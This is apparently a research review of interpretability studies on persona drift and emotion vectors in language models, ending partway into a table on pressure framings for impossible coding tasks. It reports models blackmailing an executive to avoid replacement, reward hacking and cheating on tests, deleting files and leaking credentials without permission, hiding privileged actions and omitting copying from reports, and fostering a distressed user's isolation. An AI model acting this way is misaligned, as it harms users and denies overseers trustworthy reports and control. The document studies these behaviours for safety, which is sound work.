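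The opposite error is also possible, because a model's manner can change a great deal while its projection onto a relevant direction hardly changes. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* gave three small models prompts such as "You are a cynical person" and scored their replies to people seeking support. The persona prompts changed one score, which rated expressed warmth and concern from 0 to 2, by as much as 0.74. They changed the alignment between the models' activations and a direction for this kind of warmth by at most 0.055, on a scale from −1 to 1.

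The two numbers are on different scales, so for comparison the researchers steered the models along the warmth direction and measured both again. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the score and the alignment together, whereas persona prompts could change the score with much less movement in the alignment. In Qwen, even steering had a weak effect on the alignment. The drop of 0.74 came from Qwen playing the cynic, so the gap is less striking than it appears from the two headline figures. Llama's score still fell by 0.55 when it played the cynic, though, and most of the shift that personas cause lies outside all three empathy directions.

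The Assistant Axis comes from hundreds of roles, so it is broader than a direction for warmth, but it is still a single direction. In Qwen, the third principal component separates caregivers and counsellors from spies and saboteurs. Projecting the therapy-like conversations onto that component as well would help show what kind of character the model had moved towards.

### Whether drift causes harmful replies

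Lu and colleagues next tested whether models behave worse when they are far from the Assistant. They had each model play one of the 275 roles, answer a harmless question, and then respond to a harmful request. Ten harmless questions per role and 440 harmful requests gave 1.21 million combinations. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model went along with the harmful request. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Harmful replies rarely followed first replies near the Assistant end. At the other end, harmfulness depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

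These models had moved away from the Assistant because they were assigned a role, so the correlation is weak evidence about users in distress. Lu and colleagues relied on case studies to examine those users. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone. As the projection fell, Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always be there, supported the user's withdrawal from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, a user became attached to Llama, which began to claim a special bond with them and finally endorsed their wish to leave the world behind.

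A falling projection and worsening replies could both result from what the user was writing, so Lu and colleagues tested the link with activation capping. It replaces the activations h at a given layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, capping adds enough of v to raise it to τ. In the earlier example, the two activations were 3 and 4, v was (0.6, 0.8), and the projection was 5. With τ set to 7, the minimum is −2, so capping adds 2v and the activations become 4.2 and 5.6. With τ set to 4, the activations don't change.

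Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ close to the default Assistant's average projection, so the cap corrects even fairly small drops. Performance on four benchmarks, including one for emotional intelligence, stayed about the same. They then replayed the case studies with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen still offered support but steered the user towards other people, and Llama responded to the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

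I think this is good evidence that activations along the axis can control how a model treats a vulnerable user, but weaker evidence that the drop in projection caused the original replies. Pushing a model towards the Assistant might make it more professional and cautious whatever had gone wrong, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The control suggested earlier, along an unrelated direction, would be useful here too, and testing many more conversations would show how reliable the improvement is.

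The replays also changed more than the harmful replies. The cap was on from the first turn, so the model never wrote the earlier messages in which it had posed as the user's only confidant. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written in a conversation, so removing those messages might have been enough to prevent the harmful replies. Researchers could separate this effect from the cap's direct effect by keeping the original conversation up to the harmful reply and capping only that reply. If the model still encouraged the user to withdraw from other people, its earlier messages would be a more likely cause than its position on the axis at that moment.

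## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To check whether drift from the Assistant is partly a change of mood, we need a separate measure of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found that the emotion Claude represents just before it replies can differ greatly from the emotion in the user's message, and that changing these representations changes Claude's behavior.

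### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and over 200,000 in all. The topics were the same for every emotion, so subject matter alone shouldn't distinguish one emotion's stories from another's.

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activations. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and calculated a vector for each emotion:

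emotion vector = mean activations over that emotion's stories − mean activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as narrative style. To remove other influences unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components that accounted for half of the variation. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those components. For example, if a vector were (3, 4) and the only neutral component were the direction (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). This step made the measurements less noisy, but the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

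### Do the vectors track meaning or vocabulary?

In large collections of documents and chats that were not used to make the vectors, the passages with the highest projections onto each vector illustrated the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. The main dimension along which the vectors vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

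Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might also produce it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well word meanings alone identify the emotion in a story. Another model wrote stories about 12 emotions under the same instructions as Claude's stories, which banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which are fixed records of which words tend to occur together. Averaging discards word order, but the averages still identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Even without the banned words, a story about a desperate man can mention his arrest, his lost job and the wife who left him. Recognising emotions in stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything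 beyond vocabulary.

In the best check, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and changed only the dose. It ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the work, reports that as the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test this kind of result.

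In another version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants help getting more. The activity of the "terrified" vector did not clearly differ between the doses in the model's early layers, but in later layers it was higher for 8,000 mg. The user is equally cheerful in both messages, so tone alone can't explain the difference. Some of this activity occurred while the model was still processing the user's words, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the danger. This gives some support to Peiris's suggestion, made about Claude Mythos Preview, that such vectors represent situations.

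### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a user's emotion, such as fear, carries over to the Assistant. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. They measured the emotion vectors at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Across the eight messages, the measurements at the two points had a correlation of only 0.11.

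In one message, an annoyed user complains that Claude's last response was useless and wasted their time. Claude's reply began, "I appreciate you being direct with me", and accepted the criticism instead of copying the user's irritation. The "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon than on the user's words, as it was for all eight messages. Sofroniew and colleagues also mention calm in response to criticism as an emotion that belongs to the reply, not the user.

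The model can also respond with concern when the user is relaxed. In another example, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing to worry about. The model replies that pain lasting that long needs proper medical attention.

Next, the researchers had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the average activity of the emotion vectors over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with these averages at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings on the user's words. So the reply's emotional tone is largely set before Claude starts writing, and it doesn't simply match the user's.

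We would expect this from a model that predicts people. Someone who answers complaints for a living doesn't write like the person complaining, so copying the complaint's tone would often be a bad prediction. For the same reason, "please hurry, I'm scared" might lead to a calm or caring answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril. This may also explain why stronger expressions of fear made little difference in Zhao and colleagues' medical questions.

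The researchers chose these eight messages because they expected a mismatch, so the correlation of 0.11 doesn't show that users' emotions generally have little to do with the reply's. The correlation would presumably be much higher over messages of good news, where Claude tends to share the user's excitement. The three correlations are also barely consistent with each other. Given 0.11 and 0.87, the correlation between the user's words and the reply can be at most about 0.59, and it would reach that only if the two earlier readings determined the reply's emotion exactly. The figures therefore probably come from slightly different sets of measurements. The 0.87 covers only the first 20 tokens of a reply, where sympathy usually goes, so it reflects the opening tone and not the quality of the advice that follows.

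Another experiment resembles emotional framing more closely. A user who has been married for ten years is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow and asks what to do. In one version things have been "really hard" lately, and in the other "really good". The model's later layers differed between the versions even while processing the identical sentence about the party, and the "happy" vector was much more active at the colon in the good version. An emotional phrase early in a prompt can therefore affect the emotion that the model prepares for the reply. However, a troubled marriage is also relevant to advice about an anniversary party, so the phrase added information as well as feeling. A question with a fixed answer, such as the one about ibuprofen, would better separate the effect of the feeling from that of the information.

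The model doesn't seem to have a special set of emotion vectors for the Assistant. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a different set for those of the other party. The model reuses both sets whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. A high reading for "afraid" therefore doesn't show who is afraid unless researchers also know whose turn it is and where in the text they took the reading.

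### Steering Claude's preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

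They then steered half of the activities, adding an emotion vector only while the model processed the words describing them. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, each vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

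These effects are large, but smaller than the gaps between very different activities. Adding 212 points to the score for fraud would still leave it almost 600 points below formatting tables. It is also unclear whether the steering made the Assistant happier. The researchers added the vector to the description of an option, so they may only have made that option seem more pleasant, and even a person in a neutral mood prefers pleasant activities.

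### Blackmail, cheating and agreement

The blackmail tests measure what the model does instead of the preferences it states. Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases, while the released model rarely does.

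The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep the affair quiet, where the desperation was the executive's rather than Alex's. Its activation rose again when Alex reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when Alex went back to routine emails.

Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% with steering toward desperation and fell to 0% with steering in the opposite direction.

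Other vectors had more complicated effects:

- **Angry:** Moderate steering increased blackmail. With stronger steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A count of blackmail attempts alone would make this look like an improvement.
- **Nervous:** Reducing this vector increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.
- **Happy and sad:** As Williams points out, steering with either one reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't determine its effect.

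One explanation for the last result is that blackmail takes several steps of planning, and any large change to the activations might disrupt them. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test this. Disruption is less likely to explain the effect of "desperate", since it would have to make an elaborate plan more common.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution was too slow, Claude identified a mathematical property that the test lists shared and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. This is reward hacking, or passing the visible test without doing what the task asks. Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating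 and subsided when the shortcut passed. The failures caused the rise without any emotional wording from a user, so this result leaves open how pressure in users' prompts affects the model.

Steering with the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and its text filled with capitalised outbursts and celebration. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. An emotion vector can thus change what a model does without producing emotional language that a reader would notice.

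Williams reports that steering with the "loving" vector increased sycophancy, the tendency to please the user even when this makes replies less accurate. This suggests another explanation for the friendly, uncritical replies that distressed users sometimes get. The "loving" vector was already more active before Claude's replies to all eight of the mismatched messages. If distress raises it further, the Assistant might agree too readily because the model represents it as more loving, without shifting towards a different character such as a friend. Measuring this vector and the Assistant Axis during the same conversations would show which changes first, and whether agreement correlates more closely with one of them.

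### A change of mood or of persona

The emotion vectors are active more briefly than would be expected if the model's traits had changed. The "desperate" vector becomes less active when the tests pass. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity for the Assistant's emotional state, although the model can recover earlier emotions by attending to the tokens where it represented them.

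Even "mood" may suggest something that lasts too long. Goldenberg and Gross describe human emotions as longer than reflexes and shorter than moods, while these vectors mostly reflect the current or upcoming phrase. Still, most of the evidence fits a change of mood better than a change of persona, since a helpful assistant can be loving towards a grieving user and alarmed by an overdose while keeping the same persona.

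*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) takes a similar distinction from Aristotle, between passing emotions (*pathē*) and a stable disposition to respond in certain ways (*hexis*). Zare argues that current language models have organised representations of emotion but lack what would make a lasting character, such as a history that shapes their values and a stake in their own survival. The persona-shift account requires much less, because a persona can be a character in the way Hamlet is, with traits that help to predict its next line, even if the model has no lasting character of its own.

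A persona shift is still plausible, because the vectors come from stories about people. The characters in 1,200 stories of desperation probably differ from those in 1,200 stories of calm in more than how they feel. More of them may be poor, cornered or willing to break rules. Subtracting the average over all emotions removes only what the stories share, so the "desperate" vector may also partly represent these other traits. Steering with it could then make the model simulate a character who is less scrupulous as well as more desperate.

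The experiments don't settle this. The blackmail tests didn't start from the plain Assistant, because the model was already playing Alex, a role with its own name and job. Williams notes that the same vectors are active when Claude expresses sadness in its normal voice and when a user asks it to play a sad character. The vectors therefore can't be used to distinguish a sad Assistant from an Assistant playing someone sad. Williams also notes that Sofroniew and colleagues didn't directly test how the vectors depend on the persona.

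Researchers could test whether steering with "desperate" changes only the mood or brings in a new character by asking the steered model questions unrelated to the task, about its identity, its values or ordinary facts. If only the mood has changed, the answers should sound strained but otherwise stay the same, and the projection onto the Assistant Axis should change no more than it does when the default Assistant describes something upsetting. If the character is new, its values should differ. Researchers could also make new vectors from stories in which the same character, with the same history, is desperate in one version and calm in the other. If these vectors increased cheating as much as the originals, the emotion would explain the cheating better than the kind of person would.

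Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors should be called emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, but they argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, where the vectors affect the output in the same way as any other feature of the context. If so, the vectors are representations of emotion concepts, which Sofroniew and colleagues also accept. A represented emotion can still explain behaviour, as in the comparison with a method actor.

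Their claim that attention never changes also needs testing. The structure of the computation is fixed, but how much a model draws on each earlier token depends on its activations, which steering alters. Researchers could look for the effects of human moods that Williams lists, such as interpreting ambiguous events pessimistically when in a bad mood. If steering with "afraid" made Claude read an ambiguous medical result as more worrying, the effect would resemble a mood more than a change of tone.

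### What post-training did to the vectors

The vectors seem to come from pre-training, as Anthropic says, and work on smaller models supports this. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering moved the measured emotion in the intended direction in all nine models tested, five of them base models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B responded to "desperate" almost identically before and after post-training, so a model can represent desperation before developers train it to be an assistant.

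Post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the activity of the "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors and reduced that of vectors for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". The changes were similar for neutral prompts and for dangerous, high-stakes ones. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training made the same adjustment in every context instead of teaching special reactions to difficult situations.

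Williams takes this as a sign that the emotional profile depends on the persona. A change that is similar in every situation resembles a change of temperament, and the persona selection model would explain it as the selection of a quieter, more thoughtful character. On this view, the persona sets how active each emotion usually is, and a prompt temporarily raises or lowers it. However, a general damping of intense emotions could produce the same measurements without selecting a different character. The character explanation would be stronger if the model also became more reflective in ways unrelated to emotion, such as checking its answers more often.

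### How far an ordinary prompt moves them

Steering shows how adding a vector affects the model, but a user's wording may never change the model's activations as much. In the preference experiment, the researchers added vectors half as large as the model's average activations. A sentence such as "get this wrong and I'll have you shut down" might change activation along the "desperate" vector by much less, or change it on the user's words but not at the colon after "Assistant".

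A vector that can control a model's behaviour may still contribute little to it in normal use. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracked which tasks the model preferred. Adding the direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. But removing it left the model's natural choices essentially unchanged, so other parts of the model must have been enough to produce them.

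The blackmail results are better in this respect, because steering away from desperation reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 0%, which suggests that the desperation the model represented without steering was part of the cause. But steering may also have made the model calmer than it would ever normally be, and a model that calm might refuse to blackmail anyone, whatever the original cause was.

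Researchers could connect these results to emotional framing by measuring how much a threat changes the "desperate" reading just before the reply, then steering a neutral prompt by the same amount. Suppose strong steering raises cheating by 40 percentage points and a threat shifts the reading a tenth as much. If the effect were proportional, that shift would raise cheating by 4 points. But the effect of "angry" changed direction as steering became stronger, so the effect of "desperate" may not be proportional, and researchers would have to steer by the amount the threat actually produces.

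## Positive emotion and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards calm made blackmail and cheating less common. Within a week of that result, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite for a different behaviour in a newer model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes early versions that sometimes deleted users' files without asking. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common, and steering towards frustration made them less common. The researchers didn't vary the emotional wording of users' prompts, but their experiments still matter for the persona-shift account because they tested emotion vectors and persona vectors on the same behaviour.

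### Replaying the moments before the damage

The problem arose in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which Claude works on software largely by itself. Mythos Preview sometimes took actions that are hard to undo, without permission or against an explicit instruction. Besides deleting files, it overwrote another developer's work, changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question, and posted private credentials publicly. Anthropic ran the experiments on an earlier version in which the problem was worse, and believes the final version takes such actions much less often and less severely.

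The researchers collected transcripts from the company's own use of Claude Code, cut each one off just before a destructive action, and had the model continue from there. Sometimes the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and sometimes it acted immediately. It was generally less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first, apparently because reasoning drew attention to the risks.

They then steered the model with many emotion vectors, persona vectors and autoencoder features. Three groups had reliable effects. The last column of the table gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart, as reported in *Section 4b*, an online summary of this part of the system card.

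| Vectors | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions | Approximate change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More | +4 |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer | −5 to −6 |
| Rigorous personas ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer | −5 to −6 |

Each change is the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted, so the effect relative to no steering is probably about half as large. These effects are small compared with those on blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. But the design avoids one problem with the blackmail results, which is that steering of any kind might have disrupted the plan. Adding and subtracting a vector should disrupt the model about equally, so the disruption should mostly cancel out.

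The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers compared turns before a destructive action with turns in similar transcripts before a harmless pause to reason. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions and rigour were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the gap for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the last five actions. If the readings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.6 means that a turn before a destructive action has a higher reading than a turn before a harmless pause only about two times in three, so a monitor that relied on this reading alone would raise many false alarms.

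The comparison is also flawed because the model paused to reason in every harmless case. The difference in readings may therefore come from acting versus pausing and have little to do with harm. Positive emotion might rise just as much before the model runs a harmless test without reasoning first. Including such harmless actions would show whether the rise is specific to destructive ones.

### Emotion and persona vectors side by side

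Most of the earlier evidence came from studies that focused on one kind of vector, so comparing moods with personas also meant comparing different models and behaviours. Here the model, transcripts and outcome were the same for both. The "perfectionist" and frustration vectors each reduced destructive actions and made the model reason more, which suggests that these actions don't depend only on mood or only on which character is acting.

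One explanation is that the two kinds of vector work separately but lead to the same step. A worried assistant and a perfectionist one might each stop to check before deleting a folder. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning while they steer it. If the "perfectionist" vector then no longer reduces deletions, the extra reasoning probably caused the reduction.

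Alternatively, the "paranoid" and "cautious" vectors may overlap. Paranoid characters in stories spend a lot of time checking things, so the "paranoid" vector could include part of the "cautious" one. The angle between them would show how much they overlap.

They can't be identical, though, judging by a comparison with the base model. On matched transcripts, post-training made the rigour vectors more active but left the emotion vectors about as active as before. This fits the persona selection model quite well, since post-training seems to have made the Assistant character more careful without making it more anxious. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, post-training made the "broody" and "gloomy" vectors more active.

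The drop in rigour before destructive actions is the closest thing here to a natural persona shift. But a drop over a few actions could equally be a lapse by the same character, since careful people are sometimes careless. Asking the model unrelated questions at that point would help tell the two apart.

The base model's behaviour gives the persona-shift account some further support. When it continued transcripts cut off before a destructive action, it took such actions somewhat more often than the post-trained model did. A base model has no settled Assistant persona, so it may have inferred from the transcript that a reckless agent was writing. Anthropic warns that the transcripts may already contain subtle signs of bad behaviour, which are the kind of evidence a model would use to make that inference. The model might also have copied the pattern of commands without representing an author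 at all.

### Why unpleasant emotions might make a model careful

Jack Lindsey, who leads an Anthropic team that studies the psychology of its models, suggested an explanation in Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*. He said negative emotions in the model may go with more caution or deliberation, but that he wasn't sure. The system card similarly suggests that since people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act, negative emotion vectors may push the model to stop and think, while positive ones may push it to act immediately.

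One result from Sonnet 4.5 fits this idea, since reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common. The effects of calm are harder to reconcile with it. Adding "calm" to Sonnet 4.5 reduced cheating, yet adding "peaceful" and "relaxed" to Mythos Preview increased destructive actions. Both the models and the behaviours differ. After repeated failures on an impossible task, a calm model may be more willing to admit defeat than to put effort into cheating. But deleting the wrong folder takes no effort, and a relaxed model may be more likely to do it because it doesn't stop to check.

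Pleasantness may also not be what matters. Platformer describes Claude as acting "gleefully", but peaceful and relaxed are quiet states, whereas frustration and paranoia are tense ones. If most of the vectors in each group are like these examples, tension may explain the extra caution better than unpleasantness. Steering with "excited", which is pleasant and tense, and "gloomy", which is unpleasant and quiet, would distinguish between the two explanations.

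Another episode in the system card suggests that the model represents danger as partly unpleasant. A user asked Mythos Preview to submit code with a digital signature. The model replied that it lacked the credentials, and the user said, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

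When the researchers turned this feature down, the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky method. Turning the feature up made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. In some other settings, turning up a feature of this kind moderately made the bad action more common, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the action and its wrongness, so weak activation makes the model think of the action, while strong activation also makes it disapprove.

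The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature were all for unpleasant, tense emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for about 1.7% (0.13 squared) of the feature's squared length. All 171 vectors together might account for more, but measuring only "disgusted" would miss almost everything the feature represents.

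### Situations instead of emotions

Peiris argues that emotion vectors in general may give only this kind of partial view. The functional-emotions hypothesis is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. Her alternative is that the model represents its situation, including how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and then does what usually comes next in such situations. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters will pick up part of the model's representation of having few options. The vector would then be a proxy for what drives the behaviour.

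Suppose a model represents only how few options remain and how closely someone is watching, and the "desperate" vector points along the first. A model with a clear plan for hiding a mistake from a watchful user would have a high value only on the second. Its "desperate" reading would stay near zero while it did something a safety monitor should catch.

Peiris's first piece of evidence is the result for destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotion but perfectionism is a trait, so it is hard to explain in terms of emotion why their vectors have the same effect. The shared effect is unsurprising if both vectors move the model into a situation that calls for care.

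Peiris also draws on an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when the model doubted that this would work. At the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds it hard to explain satisfaction with a wrong proof as an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. She thinks the readings instead follow the model's situation, which changed from having no way to proceed to having one.

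Steering Sonnet 4.5 with "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes in a composed tone. Peiris also argues that if desperation were the cause, more of this extra cheating should look desperate. She later gets the result backwards, citing it as a case in which steering changed the model's manner but not its behaviour, when in fact cheating increased and the manner could stay composed.

Finally, desperation precedes cheating, but other unpleasant emotions prevent destructive actions. A defender of the hypothesis could explain this conflict by saying that different emotions have different effects, but Peiris replies that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Her own account needs only one mechanism, in which different situations lead to different actions.

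### What a defender could answer

The argument from the wrong proof is the weakest. Human emotions depend on what people believe about their situation, and students often feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Emotions usually follow how likely success appears to be. It also isn't strange for the Assistant to cheat while sounding composed, since many desperate people keep their voices steady, and post-training may have taught the Assistant not to display strong feelings.

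The conflicting results for desperation and paranoia are a problem only if we expect all unpleasant emotions to act alike, since fear makes people hesitate and anger makes them rash. Peiris is right that a theory that assigns a new emotion to each result explains nothing, so its defenders should say in advance what each vector will do. But explanations based on how the model represents its situation have the same problem. If a model deletes a folder, one can always say afterward that it represented itself as a capable agent with a clear path, and if it refuses, that it represented the risk.

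A defender of the persona-shift account can also answer that Peiris's situations include characters, such as a decisive agent with a clear path and an agent managing a known violation. To predict what happens next, a model needs to represent what kind of agent this is as well as the circumstances. Anthropic's comparison with a method actor fits this answer, since an actor works out what a character feels from what is happening in the scene.

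The persona vectors also offer a way to separate character from situation. If they come from different personalities answering the same questions, as Lu and colleagues' role vectors do, only the character changes. The effect of "perfectionist" on deletions is then easier to attribute to character than to situation, though a perfectionist may also see more situations as risky.

### Running both kinds of probe on the same episodes

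Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes Anthropic has already analysed. In one, Mythos Preview found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, then made the code erase itself. In another, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but the system card doesn't report emotion vector readings for either episode. For the failed proof, it reports emotion readings but no autoencoder feature readings.

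Peiris wants researchers to apply the missing probes to each case. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the model conceals something, they don't capture the part of its internal state that matters for safety. If they rise and fall with the concealment features, the emotional account remains viable. For the failed tasks, if features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time, she would consider desperation a by-product of the situation rather than a cause of the cheating.

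The first test would be useful for safety whichever theory is right, because a flat reading would mean that emotion monitoring misses concealment. It would be less useful for deciding between the theories. Concealment could be unemotional even if desperation causes cheating elsewhere, and active vectors wouldn't refute Peiris's hypothesis, which allows emotion vectors to respond partly to the situation. The timing test has a similar problem. For example, a person who sees that time is running out may become desperate and then cheat. The perception comes first, but the desperation can still be part of the cause.

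Two later system cards come close to this test. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described a Claude-based investigator that started from transcripts of worrying behaviour and examined them with tools including autoencoder features. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described probes, some of them for emotions, that ran on every transcript during most of post-training. An investigator then examined the worrying transcripts these probes flagged, mainly with a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions but can invent details.

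In one case, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had copied from a reference solution and left this out of its final report. The descriptions of its activations mentioned making the choice look like good engineering. So an emotion probe can respond during concealment, although most people would not have predicted boredom. But the investigators examined this transcript because the probe had responded, so it can't show how often emotion probes fail to respond when a model hides something. To find out, researchers would first have to collect episodes of concealment and then check the emotion vectors in all of them.

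Removing the emotion directions and checking whether the behaviour changes would give better evidence about causes. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two small Qwen models that judged whether tweets were positive or negative. They removed the part of the activations that lay along eight emotion directions, then did the same with random directions, matched so that the activations changed by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews the extra losses were about 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

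Even the clearer result doesn't show that the mechanism is specifically emotional, because the emotion directions also contain information about whether a text is favourable. The equivalent experiment in Mythos Preview would be to remove the emotion directions from a feature, such as the one for risky code, and steer with what remains. If that changed the model's behaviour just as much, Peiris's proxy explanation would look much stronger.

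## Pressure, criticism and threats on coding tasks

Peiris's question, whether a model responds to feelings or to the situation it represents, also arises when the pressure comes from a user. "Your code has failed again" is unpleasant, but it also contains information about the code. Researchers have studied such messages mainly with coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. Cheating is easy to detect in these tasks because any code that passes the tests must break a rule. In these experiments, criticism after repeated failure seems to increase cheating, while threats of shutdown mostly don't. Telling the model what it is allowed to do has a larger effect than either.

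### Eight follow-ups to an impossible task

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on four impossible coding tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed time without a loop. After the model's first attempt, a follow-up message reported the test results in one of eight framings. Each framing had 20 runs, five per task.

A program searched the final replies for honest wording, such as "impossible" or "cannot", and for shortcut wording, such as "hardcode" or "visible tests". It also ran the code on three tests the model had seen and three hidden ones.

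| Framing | Content of the follow-up | Honest wording | Shortcut wording | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Request for "the most truthful" answer | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | Question about why the task is impossible | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | Praise, and "honesty here is the right move" | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | Comparison with teammates who succeeded | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Approval | Senior leadership is watching | 0 | 0 | 9 |
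| Threat | The project may end; nobody is checking the hidden tests | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency | The system is down; request for code that works on "the visible inputs" | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure | "A narrow shortcut is acceptable" | 0 | 11 | 5 |

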